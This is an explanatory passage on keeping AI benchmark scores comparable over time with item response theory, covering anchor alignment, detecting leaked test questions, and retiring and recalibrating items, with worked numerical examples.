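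Under the 1PL model, a shift is usually enough. Under the 2PL model, the unit of the scale can change too, and the evaluator can measure that change by comparing the spread of the anchors' old and new values. If their standard deviation was 1.2 and is now 0.8, the evaluator multiplies the new values by 1.5 and then adds 1.3, which takes the anchors' average from −0.6 back to 0.4.

An error in the shift moves every question and model by the same amount, so a few anchors are not enough. If anchors vary around the common shift with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, five anchors estimate it with a standard error of about 0.22 logits, and 20 reduce that to about 0.11. Each anchor should also be a question that some models in each group solve and others fail, so that its difficulty can be estimated reliably both times.

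### Leaked questions

Alignment relies on each anchor's difficulty staying the same. If an anchor leaks into training data, models can answer it from memory, and its difficulty drops for reasons unrelated to the scale.

Suppose one of ten anchors leaks. After refitting, its difficulty falls by 5.0 logits, while the other nine each fall by 1.0. The average fall is 1.4, so the evaluator adds 1.4 logits instead of 1.0. Every question then seems 0.4 logits harder than it is, and every new model seems 0.4 logits stronger.

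An evaluator can easily find a single leaked anchor by looking at each anchor's change separately. In the example, the median fall is still 1.0, so the leaked anchor stands out, and the evaluator can remove it and recalculate the shift. But if most of the anchors leak at once, they become easier together, which looks exactly like a real improvement in ability. Keeping some anchors private guards against this, and GIM's 205 private problems could serve that purpose.

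Another warning sign is success on questions that a model should not be able to answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the task description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests the model had information about the later code.

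OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to elicit details they had not been given. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact parts of the problem text for some tasks. This is stronger evidence of exposure than a high score, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it.

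Wrong answer keys can also help reveal leaks. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, trained to score other models' responses, agreed with the listed answer on 78% of the preference questions they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. They say this is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a leak, because the model might share the biases of whoever wrote the labels. A maintainer could keep some questions with known wrong keys in the test, leave them out of the score, and watch for models that match those keys unusually often.

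### When to retire, replace and recalibrate

Under GIM's published maintenance plan, Patel and colleagues intend to retire a public problem if there is credible evidence that models have memorised it, then recalibrate the remaining problems and rescore the leaderboard. They take reports of errors and leaks through a public issue tracker, and they number each release so that anyone publishing a score can state which version they used. They have not committed to a fixed schedule.

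Retiring a few problems reduces precision only slightly. If 30 of GIM's 820 problems were removed and all were equally informative, the standard error of a model's estimated ability would rise by 2%. The plan doesn't define credible evidence, though, so maintainers still have to decide case by case. It would be reasonable to look more closely at an anchor whose difficulty has fallen far more than that of the others.

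Patel and colleagues expect old ability estimates to remain interpretable after an update, because their scoring formula works on any subset of the problems. This holds while the difficulties stay fixed, but a full refit can move the scale, and old and new estimates are then comparable only after the two scales are aligned. Scoring every model again on the new version avoids the problem for the leaderboard, but not for numbers already published elsewhere.

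A new model does not by itself require a refit. When Patel and colleagues left out each of their 47 reported configurations in turn and recalibrated on the rest, no configuration's ability changed by more than 0.063 logits. This test is somewhat easy because the 47 configurations come from only 22 models, so the calibration usually still included the same model at another reasoning setting. A maintainer can score new models on the existing scale until their abilities approach the difficulty of the hardest questions or the anchors begin to drift apart. Truong and colleagues recommend adding new models to the fault checks every quarter.

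A maintainer can move questions that every current model solves to a reserve set instead of deleting them, because they are still useful for measuring small or older models. Removing them from the main pool lowers percentage scores even when the models haven't changed. If a model solves 80 of 100 questions, removing 20 that it always solves lowers its score from 80% to 75%. Ability estimates on an aligned scale avoid this false decline.

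Each replacement should have about the same measured difficulty as the question it replaces, unless the designer wants to change the profile.

### Epoch AI's common scale

The research group Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale using the method of Ho and colleagues, which treats each benchmark as a single large question. Models tested on more than one benchmark serve the same purpose as anchor questions within a benchmark, because comparing a model's scores on two benchmarks shows how much harder one is than the other.

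Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Its ability is then 2 logits above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 logit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 logits harder. If another model takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, its expected score on the old one is about 95%. The real method fits many models and benchmarks together and uses WinoGrande to set the scale's zero point and unit.

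A leak can distort these links too. If the first model had been trained on the new benchmark and scored 50% instead of 27%, the benchmark would seem only 2 logits harder than the old one. The second model's ability would then be estimated 1 logit too low, even though that model had not been trained on the benchmark. A leak to one shared model matters less when there are many.

The common scale also depends on running each benchmark the same way every time. Epoch AI labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems. In February 2026, it significantly upgraded the software that models use to work on the tasks. Better software can make the same tasks easier, so scores from before and after an upgrade belong on one scale only if some models have taken both versions.
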